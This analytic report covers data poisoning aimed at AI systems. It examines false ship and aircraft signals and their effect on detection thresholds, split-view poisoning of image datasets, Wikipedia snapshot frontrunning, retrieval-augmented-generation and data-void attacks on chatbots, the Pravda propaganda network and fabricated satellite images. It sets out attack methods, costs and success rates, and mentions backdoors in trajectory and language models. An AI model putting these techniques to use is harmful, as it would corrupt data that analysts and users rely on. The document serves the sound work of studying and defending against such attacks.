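A decoy that the defender recognises can help improve the defender's model. Zhang and colleagues point out that false detections immediately give the defender examples to train on, and a developer could use them to teach the model a separate category for fakes. The adversary then has to build a better decoy. In CSIS's transcript, Moore said that if a model takes six months to learn about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new disguises and retrain models themselves. Faster retraining would reduce how long each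 disguise works, but it would also leave less time to check whether an object was real before the next model learned from it.

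## False ship, aircraft and navigation signals

Most data on ship and aircraft movements comes from radio messages, and the companies that collect them often can't tell from a single message whether it is true. A ship can therefore put a false record into an archive by sending a false message, without anyone building a decoy.

### What the signals contain

The positions come from satellite navigation. Each satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, converts the delay into a distance and solves one equation for each satellite:

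$$\rho_i=\lVert r-s_i\rVert+c\,b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $r$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is the error in the receiver's clock and $c$ is the speed of light. The receiver's position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, note that civilian GPS signals usually have neither encryption nor proof of origin. This makes them vulnerable to spoofing, in which a stronger counterfeit signal gives the receiver false timings, so it calculates a false position while appearing to work normally. Jamming drowns out the real signals, so the receiver loses its position. News reports and tracking companies often use "jamming" for both.

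A ship's AIS transponder broadcasts the calculated position every two seconds to three minutes. International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. A position report is only 168 bits long and contains nothing that proves who sent it. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems et al., 2026) lists the report's main contents, which include the ship's identity number, position, speed, course, heading and status, such as "at anchor".

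Aircraft use ADS-B in much the same way. Radar sends out a signal and waits for a response, while an ADS-B antenna only receives the position the aircraft has calculated from GPS (*Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems*, 2022). According to *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025), ADS-B has no security controls to stop an attacker from adding, altering or suppressing messages.

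Both systems can therefore fail in two ways. Someone can send a false message, or an honest crew can broadcast a wrong position because a counterfeit signal has misled their receiver.

### From radio messages to tracks for sale

Antennas on shore pick up AIS messages from up to about 200 kilometres away, and satellites cover the open ocean. Companies combine messages with the same identity number into a track and sell the tracks. Spire Global, which supplied the main data for Raymaker and colleagues, sells to governments, including Canada's.

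Some providers remove implausible positions before they pass the data on. This protects customers who train models on the tracks, although plausible false positions still get through. Filtering also removes evidence of interference, so Winkel and colleagues chose a less filtered feed.

An attacker may be able to plant false ship positions without a transmitter. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes simulated sailing races in 2019 and 2020 whose organiser fed invented boat positions into a public site that accepts data from contributors. Such sites pass their data to other providers and to subscription services. Analysts noticed the boats because antennas on shore seemed to be receiving their signals from hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic.

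### Ships that lie about themselves

The tanker Skipper broadcast false positions in July 2025, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). Outside interference first moved its reported position to an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, its operators probably began to falsify the track themselves. A satellite radar image from that night showed no ship at the reported position, although the Skipper is 333 metres long. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four other tankers broadcast false Black Sea positions between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

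Insurers and ports treat a switched-off transponder as a warning sign, so a crew may broadcast a false track instead to keep the ship's record continuous. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably falsifying their own positions in the winter of 2024–25. The lower figure includes only ships with sustained implausible movement, while the higher one includes any ship with even one implausible report.

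A model trained on these records to recognise normal traffic learns that the tanker was waiting at sea and gets no example of its port call. One ship makes little difference to a model of worldwide traffic, but if the model keeps a profile of each ship, it can learn the false behaviour as normal for that ship. If many smugglers claim to wait in the same place, the model may also learn to treat that place as an ordinary anchorage.

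### Tracks for ships that were elsewhere

In February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch found an unusual pattern in the technical details of the false messages. It then searched its worldwide archive and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

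The analysts compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images. In every case, the image showed no ship where the suspicious track placed one. On September 17, 2020, for example, AIS placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland, but a satellite photograph showed none of them there. When the 15 vessels had normal tracks, the images always showed a ship in the right place. The other suspected tracks remain unconfirmed, often because no satellite passed at the right time.

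In June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam placed both ships at the dock in Odessa.

Global Fishing Watch doesn't know who made the tracks or how they entered the data. They appeared only in data from antennas on shore, not from satellites, and one antenna in Poland supposedly received a position from more than 300 miles away, well beyond normal range. This suggests that someone inserted at least some of the positions into the data without broadcasting them from the reported location.

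These tracks are harder for a developer to remove than one that puts a ship in a desert, because most of them follow believable routes at places where warships would normally use AIS. They could also have a large effect on a model of naval traffic, because warships aren't required to broadcast and often stay silent, so a few invented voyages can make up much of a ship's record. Some suspected tracks showed ships from NATO and allied navies entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk. A model trained on enough of them would treat a real incursion as less unusual.

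### Interference that moves many ships

A spoofing transmitter can give every receiver in an area a false position. Winkel and colleagues found frequent signs of this in the Baltic between mid-December 2025 and early February 2026, mainly around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Some ships sailed normally past the Danish island of Bornholm before their reported positions jumped towards Kaliningrad. Several ships then appeared to move around the same smooth circle.

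Similar circles appeared near Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, in January 2026. Ships' reported positions there had been unreliable for at least a year. Raymaker and colleagues counted between 902 and 2,297 affected ships across the Black Sea from late November 2024 to early February 2025, again depending on how strictly they defined an anomaly.

Satellite navigation interference in the Gulf became much worse after the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 1,735 interference events affecting 655 cargo ships in the first days of the war. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) described at least a dozen false clusters of ships, some with more than 200, and ships that seemed to be travelling at over 100 knots. According to The National's *Ship captains told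 to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that interference affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June.

Windward's *Top Geopolitical Risks Q1 2026* (2026) reports 959,627 events in the Gulf in three months, far more than Lloyd's List, and 7,630 in the Black Sea. The Gulf figure averages up to about 870 events for each of the more than 1,100 ships Windward counted as affected there, while Lloyd's List had fewer than three per ship. The periods differ, but the two companies must also define an event very differently. Counts of ships are easier to compare, though they also vary. Windward reported that nearly 1,100 ships were affected within 24 hours of the start of the war, while Lloyd's List, which counts only cargo ships, reported 276 on the first day.

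*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on March 10, interference near the United Arab Emirates made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. A simple speed limit would remove a tanker that appeared to move at 100 knots, but it might not remove these tracks. The analytics company Kpler had to filter out false crossings and port calls. A developer who didn't do the same could train a model on voyages that never took place.

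False routes can also recur. In January 2025, interference in the Red Sea moved the reported positions of at least a dozen ships onto a straight line near Port Sudan. The container ship MSC Antonia appeared on a line at the same latitude, to five decimal places (about one metre), before it ran aground in May. A model that identifies shipping lanes from repeated tracks could therefore mistake this line for an unusually regular lane.

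### Silence

In the week to August 6, 2026, AIS showed 39 ships making a full passage through the Strait of Hormuz, about 4 percent of the pre-war average. The figure comes from the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) by UKMTO, a British service that passes security warnings to merchant ships. The overview's traffic map leaves out ships that crossed without transmitting. JMIC (2026), a multinational centre that advises shipping, gave a similar warning about its own counts in March.

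A model trained on this period would learn that the strait is nearly empty and that its typical users are ships willing to transmit. It would have no examples of ships crossing without transmitting. When ordinary traffic returned, the model might also flag much of it as abnormal.

A gap in a ship's track may occur because the crew switched off the transponder, the signal was too weak for the nearest antenna to pick up, or jamming left the ship without a position to report. Winkel and colleagues found an area of about 25 by 50 kilometres near St Petersburg with no reported positions for three days, but could not tell whether interference or poor reception was the cause.

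*Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data* (2020) reports nearly 100 percent accuracy in detecting transponders that had been switched off. However, the study labelled a record as an anomaly whenever the number of consecutive missing messages exceeded a set limit, so the result shows that the model learned this rule, not that it could recognise a crew's intentions.

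### How interference becomes normal

Suppose a developer wants to flag ships that stray from a shipping lane. For each position report, the program measures the distance $d$ from the centre of the lane. The developer sets the alarm threshold $T$ so that 1 percent of the training reports exceed it:

$$P(d>T)=\alpha,\qquad \alpha=0.01$$

In an archive of 10,000 genuine reports, 100 are more than 4 kilometres from the centre, so the threshold is 4 kilometres. A tanker that stops 15 kilometres from the centre to transfer oil sets off the alarm.

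Interference then becomes common in the area. In the next archive of 10,000 reports, 300 are false and spread evenly between 20 and 40 kilometres from the lane. The developer assumes that the archive shows normal traffic and again sets the threshold so that 100 reports exceed it. All 100 are now false reports. If a share $q$ of the reports is false, and these lie evenly between distances $a$ and $b$, the new threshold is

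$$T=b-(b-a)\frac{\alpha}{q}=40-20\times\frac{0.01}{0.03}\approx 33\text{ km}$$

The tanker can now stop 15 kilometres from the lane without setting off the alarm, although none of the genuine ship tracks in the archive go there.

The formula applies only when the false share is larger than the alarm rate. If only 50 of the 10,000 reports were false, 50 honest ones would also have to exceed the threshold, so the threshold would stay close to 4 kilometres. More honest data would also help, as it did in the truck example. With 50,000 honest reports and the same 300 false ones, the false share would fall to about 0.6 percent.

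The effect also depends on the kind of model. A program that counts visits to each square on a map would still flag the tanker at 15 kilometres, where its data contains no ships, but would probably miss it at 30 kilometres, in the middle of the false tracks.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real data can contain enough errors to change a detection threshold. Raymaker and colleagues predicted each ship's next position and found that 1.5 percent of the reported positions were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. After they removed positions on land and speeds above 60 knots, the share fell to 0.3 percent. A threshold that flagged the 1 percent of positions farthest from their predictions would therefore be above 5 kilometres in the raw data and below it in the cleaned data. Some of the errors come from faulty transponders and shared identity numbers rather than interference.

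A model trained on worldwide data is better protected from false signals than one trained on a single region. Raymaker and colleagues found sustained anomalies in only 2,663 of more than 367,000 ships, or about 0.7 percent. A separate model for the Black Sea would be trained on a much larger share of bad data.

An attacker could also shift the threshold if the model keeps retraining on new data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning on detectors that learn the normal pattern of a signal. The attack added a series of small changes, each close enough to the current pattern to avoid an alarm, until the detector accepted the final false signal. But larger changes set off an alarm, either on the poisoned data or on clean data kept for checking, and some parts of the signal were much harder to attack than others. The experiments used artificial waves and industrial sensor data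 rather than ship tracks.

### Finding false positions

One strange ship track isn't enough to identify interference. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) notes that duplicate identity numbers, communication errors, faulty equipment and normal operations can all produce similar records. Researchers therefore look for several ships whose tracks show the same impossible movement.

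Raymaker and colleagues first tested each ship separately. In simplified form, their program predicted the next position from the last one and compared the prediction with the next report:

$$\hat p_{t+\Delta t}=p_t+v_t\,\Delta t,\qquad e=\operatorname{dist}\big(\hat p_{t+\Delta t},\,p_{t+\Delta t}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the ship's position, $v_t$ is its velocity, $\Delta t$ is the time between reports and $e$ is the error. The program flagged errors above 5 kilometres, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. A ship moving at 20 knots covers less than 2 kilometres in three minutes, so the program would flag a report that placed it 12 kilometres away. It recorded an episode if it flagged at least 70 percent of a ship's reports over half an hour. The team then searched for places where the false movements of different ships crossed.

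The team found 31 zones of possible spoofing. Outside reports supported spoofing in 13 of them, nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the evidence for the remaining nine was weaker. To check for false alarms, the team ran the first test on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged less than 1 percent of ships in each. Nobody knows the true position of every ship, so the team could not measure how much spoofing the method missed. The method misses displacements of less than 5 kilometres and most episodes shorter than half an hour, and its second stage excludes attacks on a single ship. A patient attacker trying to change what a model treats as normal traffic could stay within those limits.

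One of the nine unconfirmed zones is less convincing than the others. On December 31, 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump directly north, south, east or west, some of them by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues consider this strong evidence of spoofing, but Winkel and colleagues discard jumps in these directions because an error in one coordinate could cause them. The jumps also appeared in a separate public dataset, which makes a fault in Spire's processing unlikely but doesn't rule out errors in the messages.

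Winkel and colleagues' program flags ships only when at least two jump from the same area to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. Even so, it repeatedly flagged ships around Amsterdam, probably because of faulty data. A developer who automatically deleted every flagged track would lose some that nobody had falsified.

### Experiments on movement models

A model that predicts movement, like a language model, usually needs no human labeller, because the correct answer is whatever comes next in the data. Someone who fakes a track therefore supplies both the input and the label.

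Researchers have planted backdoors in such models using road traffic data. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes a backdoor triggered by the movement of a nearby car. The poisoned tracks look natural and keep their correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) reports that standard performance tests miss such backdoors and recommends that developers inspect the training data by hand, which would be difficult with hundreds of thousands of ships.

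*DTP-Attack* (2026) describes an evasion attack that alters a vehicle's recorded track by less than 0.45 metres. The attack made the model misjudge the vehicle's intended manoeuvre in 41 to 81 percent of cases. In separate tests, it made prediction errors 1.9 to 4.2 times larger. Such small changes would probably matter less at sea, where even a position that AIS marks as highly accurate can be off by up to 10 metres.

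None of these three studies used ship or aircraft broadcasts. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes a poisoning test for maritime AI, but notes that an accuracy test would reveal a crude attack on one class. For aircraft, *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) shows how an attack might reach a model. Its detector learned normal routes from Flightradar24, a public tracking service that collects data from thousands of ground stations. The researchers added false messages to the test flights but did not poison the training data.

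### What the interference was for

The documented interference has more immediate purposes than corrupting a model. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that Iran was probably trying to deny others the use of the Strait of Hormuz, while neighbouring countries had turned on defences against drones. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* quotes navigation researcher Todd Humphreys, who also thinks Gulf states may be disrupting signals on their own shores to divert Iranian-designed drones. The tankers were probably hiding port calls or cargoes. The false warship tracks may have been a test or an attempt to spread distrust, but nobody has established the motive.

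None of these accounts shows that anyone used false signals to poison a model. The four main real-world cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum involve a chatbot, web datasets, a propaganda network and medical data, not navigation signals. Interference meant to stop a drone isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, because it isn't intended to cause errors in a model. But false positions affect training in the same way whatever the intention, and an adversary who did want to poison a traffic model could hide his own among them.

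### Authentication and its slow adoption

A digital signature could prove who sent a message. The sender creates a code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Navigation satellites can authenticate their signals in a related way, by sending a code and then, a little later, revealing the key needed to check it. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, opened a service of this kind to civilian users in July 2025.

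Neither method deals with every kind of false or missing record.

| Problem | Signed AIS or ADS-B messages | Authenticated navigation signals |
|---|---|---|
| A ship lies about its position | No help, because the ship can sign a false report | No help |
| Someone invents a track for another ship | The false track lacks a valid signature | No help |
| Interference moves many ships | No help, because honest ships sign wrong positions | The receiver can reject many counterfeits, but may then have no position |
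| A ship is silent | No help | No help |

An attacker can get around the authentication of navigation signals by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them after a delay, so that the codes are valid but the timing is false. Existing receivers also need new software or hardware to check the codes.

Signing AIS messages is difficult because they are so short. A common digital signature is 512 bits long, about three times the length of a position report. Ships share the same radio channels, so longer messages would leave less room for other ships' messages in a crowded port. Countries would also have to agree on who issues the keys and who cancels stolen ones. Aviation has similar problems. *DAE* (2021) concludes that the available ways to secure ADS-B either give only partial protection or are prohibitively expensive.

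Until every ship has the new equipment, navigators must still see unsigned messages, because ignoring them could cause a collision. An attacker could therefore leave his false messages unsigned. A company that sells tracks for analysis, however, could mark unsigned positions as unverified so that developers could leave them out of training.

A ground station can check an aircraft's reported movement against the strength and frequency shift of its signal without any change to the message format. *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* notes that these checks depend on the attacker being unable to imitate a real aircraft's signal completely. They also use measurements that a customer may not receive with a finished track. Global Fishing Watch could find the false warships only because its data included technical details beyond position, speed and identity. To make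 similar checks, a military customer would need to buy and keep the original messages as well as the cleaned tracks.

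## False web text and fabricated satellite images

An adversary needs a transmitter or access to someone's data to put a false ship into a tracking archive, but only a website to publish a false claim. The claim can then reach an analyst's language model through scraped training text or a search tool, and Gemini on GenAI.mil is exposed to both routes.

Suppose a website reports that a port has closed when it is still open. If a developer trains a model on the page, the model may repeat the claim months later without naming a source, and the error can last until someone retrains the model. But the training data also contains other text about the port, most of which contradicts the false report. If the model instead gets the page through a search tool, the claim can appear in an answer the same day, often with a link that an analyst can check. The model doesn't change, so the error ends when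 the page drops out of the search results.

### Expired domains in image datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could gain that ability. They began with collections of captioned pictures, which developers use to train models that connect images with words. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million web addresses with a caption for each. It doesn't include the pictures, so each developer has to download them from the original websites.

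If the owner of a website that hosts a dataset's pictures stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Developers who download the dataset later then train on the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content. They found that $60 would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

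Older collections tend to be more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.7 percent of the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.5 percent of those in PubFig, a set of faces from 2010. New collections are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images.

The attacker can't change the captions, so he has to find web addresses whose captions already suit him. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. An attacker could have controlled those images for at most $1,000. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless image as indecent, and succeeded more than 90 percent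 of the time. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset, a quarter of the smallest share they cite from earlier attacks.

A detector trained on labelled satellite images wouldn't normally use such a list, but an assistant that answers questions about pictures might well contain a model that used one.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They poisoned none themselves, because their servers returned an error message instead of a picture. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.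 Hershkovitz lists "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" among his real-world cases, but Carlini and colleagues altered neither.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids automated collection from its live site and instead offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. A false edit that is on a page when the copying program reaches it stays in that copy, even if an editor deletes it from the live page a minute later. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to reach a training set. In an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, the attacker makes the edit just before the page is copied.

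When they studied it, English Wikipedia made a copy on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The job took nearly a day, and the programs went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. The team could therefore estimate from the previous copy when the next one would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the copy, while one who edits too early gives the editors time to react. If he makes each edit at an offset $a$ from the predicted time, the share of his edits that end up in the copy is

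$$S(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-r_i(a)\big)\,m_i(a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of articles, $r_i(a)$ is the chance that an editor removes the edit to article $i$ before the copy, and $m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if after. With the best offset, the share for English Wikipedia was 6.5 percent. This estimate uses the least favourable end of the range for each article's copying time but leaves out the blocks and speed limits that would stop anyone from editing millions of pages.

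Those limits matter less to an attacker who cares about one page, such as the article on a particular air base. If each attempt had an independent 6.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried before each of the 24 copies made in a year would have about an 80 percent chance of getting the false text into at least one. But the developer would have to train on an affected copy for the attack to work, and an editor who saw the same false edit every two weeks would probably lock the page.

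Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to attack because copying them takes less time and follows a more regular schedule. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The share of malicious edits that would get through ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because developers have less other text. The team made no edits and based these figures on Wikipedia's public record of past changes.

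### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now include a checksum for each image, and the team added an option to the most popular download program that rejects any image whose checksum doesn't match.

The check can also reject harmless pictures, because a picture's checksum changes when a website resizes it. Conceptual Captions, one of the six, had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who enforced the check would throw away more than half of the remaining pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless. Perhaps for this reason, three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no checksums.

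Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia's articles be copied in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours to catch a false edit, about 90 percent of articles would be safe from an attacker who didn't know the order. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the team doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

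Neither remedy works for a general archive of the web such as Common Crawl, which has no trusted original and no editors.

### Planting documents for a search tool to find

Systems that look up documents before answering use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system converts the question $q$ and every stored passage $d$ into lists of numbers, $E(q)$ and $E(d)$, so that texts on the same subject get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is

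$$s(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The system gives the highest-scoring passages to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

The model receives only the few top-ranked passages, so a large collection offers little protection. If a system gives the model five passages, and three of its million documents discuss a certain radar site, an attacker who adds five passages written to match the likely question could take all five places. Adding another million documents on other subjects would not help, but a few more good reports on the site might push the false passages out.

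*PoisonedRAG* (2024) turned this into a systematic attack. Each planted text had to rank high enough for the system to retrieve it and then lead the model to the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, and none of the defences tested was sufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced this to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

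In these experiments, the attacker chose the question in advance and could add text directly to the collection. To do that to a military system that searches its own files, an attacker would need an insider or a source that feeds those files automatically. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a search engine has to find the page and rank it above others.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted web pages turn up in chatbots' answers. They chose 56 data voids, which are topics with few or no reliable sources, and published a single page about each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics, and the planted page turned up in 31 percent of the answers. In most of these, the chatbot used the page's content and linked to it, and in a few it only listed the link.

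The choice of website made a large difference. On old domains that search engines index automatically, and on new ones that the team submitted by hand, the rate was 42.3 percent. On the remaining new domains, which search engines had to find without a submission, it was only about 8 percent, assuming each kind of domain accounted for a third of the tests. The way the user asked mattered much less. Sceptical questions lowered the rate slightly, and Guerra and colleagues could rule out only large effects from the tone of the question or the choice of chatbot.

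The chatbots attached a warning to 26.8 percent of the planted content that they cited or used. A reader might notice on an ordinary page of search results that every link leads to an unknown blog, but with a chatbot's summary, the reader would have to open the links to find this out.

The 31 percent is not directly comparable with *PoisonedRAG*'s 90 percent, because Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the page appeared, whether or not the answer endorsed its claim. They also used free consumer chatbots and assumed that the user already knew the attacker's terms, for example from a social media post. An analyst who asked a broader question might never reach the planted page.

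But intelligence work involves many data voids, because few people have written about subjects such as a minor airstrip or a newly formed missile unit. One strategy in the experiment exploited breaking news, when many people search for an event before any reliable source has described it. This happens in the first hours after a strike, when commanders want answers.

### The Pravda network in chatbot answers

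The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known case of propaganda reaching chatbots. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, reports that CheckFirst, which monitors the network, has collected more than 15 million of its articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, up from just over 7 million in the previous version of the dataset. The sites only republish posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram and official websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025.

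NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims in 2025. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, the chatbots repeated the claims in more than 33 percent of cases, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources. Because NewsGuard asked about stories that the network had already spread, the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

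In the most recent test, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the Pravda network as a source for only 2 of 30 queries, as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reported in November 2026. This lower number doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because NDR counted named sources, while NewsGuard's main figure counted repeated claims, and a chatbot can repeat a claim without naming its source. With only 30 queries, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 22 percent.

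Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) reports that a study by Alyukov and colleagues found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation and attributed the citations mainly to gaps in other coverage. Guerra and colleagues also describe the study as linking the citations to these gaps, or data voids, rather than to the flood of articles. On this account, a chatbot cites a Pravda page about an obscure Estonian politician because it finds little else, and would not cite the same site on a subject that major newspapers cover.

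This explanation fits the high rate in NewsGuard's test, since reliable sources often haven't covered invented stories. But there can be both a gap and a deliberate campaign. An operator who republishes thousands of posts in dozens of languages will fill many gaps, whether or not he has chatbots in mind, and the experiment by Guerra and colleagues shows that someone can exploit a gap on purpose with one page. If gaps are the main cause, reliable pages on neglected subjects would help, as would chatbots that tell users when they have found only one weak source.

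There is less evidence that the network has changed any model through training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it most likely found the article through a search. When it repeats a claim without a link, an outside tester can't easily tell whether the claim came from training or from a search. Earlier experiments in which 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor are a poor guide here, because a false claim about a well-known battle has to compete with thousands of accurate accounts.

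*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data. They believed they were the first to filter out state propaganda in this way. Filtering by domain removes only the original sites, however. Hershkovitz warns that the network's material has also entered Wikipedia in several languages, which developers would collect as a trusted source. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer on Wikipedia may also find the same false claim there and take it as confirmation.

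### Is the aim to influence models?

Investigators infer the Pravda network's intention from its enormous output and small readership. *TildeOpen LLM*, citing NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls flooding the training data of language models the network's "apparent primary objective". Katharina Bews, the NDR journalist who analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the network's German site, also concluded that they were meant mainly for chatbots. These inferences are reasonable, but automatic republishing costs little to run, and an operator might do it to raise its sites in ordinary search results or to show sponsors a high article count.

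Another Russian operation did put the aim in writing. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which cites Bloomberg, describes 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. A plan for Germany proposed about 200,000 web pages and changes to at least 100 items a month, to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. For Armenia, the agency proposed a website that imitated Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they describe plans, not results, and Glavcom doesn't connect the agency with the Pravda network.

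### Impostor analysts

Open-source analysts make public material more trustworthy by checking it. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that accounts impersonating these analysts appeared on social media during the 2026 war, apparently to undermine credible investigators. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chopra that open-source intelligence had developed as a way around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that "disinformation agents" were now exploiting it.

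An impostor can also invent a whole institution. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had blocked a group of Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed research centre with an address in Israel. According to РБК-Україна's *Російський слід у ChatGPT*, the institute's website named famous scholars as contributors, but 34 of the 36 articles investigators examined were copies of real academic work. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute itself produced a "sovereignty index", in which it praised Russia and criticised Western countries.

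Copying real papers makes such a site more useful to its operators, because a person or program that samples a few articles will find sound research and may then trust the index. OpenAI judged that the operation's social media posts had reached few people, but a search tool might still retrieve the website.

The same accounts used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Centrum.cz mentions a channel with that name, translated into Czech, among the sources that the German Pravda site copies. If it is the same channel, which seems likely, text from one chatbot could pass from Telegram to a Pravda page and then reach another chatbot as a search result. An analyst might then see an article, a Telegram post and a chatbot's answer that agree, though all three come from one Russian operator.

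### Fabricated satellite images

During the war with Iran, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X that it claimed showed a US radar "completely destroyed" at a base in Qatar. Chopra reports that researchers traced the "after" picture to a 2025 Google Earth image of a different US base, in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. They noticed that a row of cars stood in identical positions in the original and the altered version, but by then the image had millions of views.

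The picture therefore had a false location and date as well as faked damage. An AI detector might find the altered pixels but couldn't show that the base was in another country. Researchers showed this by finding the original, which they could do because the forger had altered a public picture.

Vantor, the satellite operator, exposed another forgery after militants attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, on January 29, 2026. Pictures online seemed to show the civilian terminal on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day, and the company's staff compared ground features in the images. Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's news bureau, told SpaceNews that the whole image had been altered and that "it was not even the right airport" (*Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*). Vantor has a commercial interest in such stories, but a same-day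 photograph is strong evidence. The check would have taken longer if no satellite had passed over that day or if thick cloud had covered the airport.

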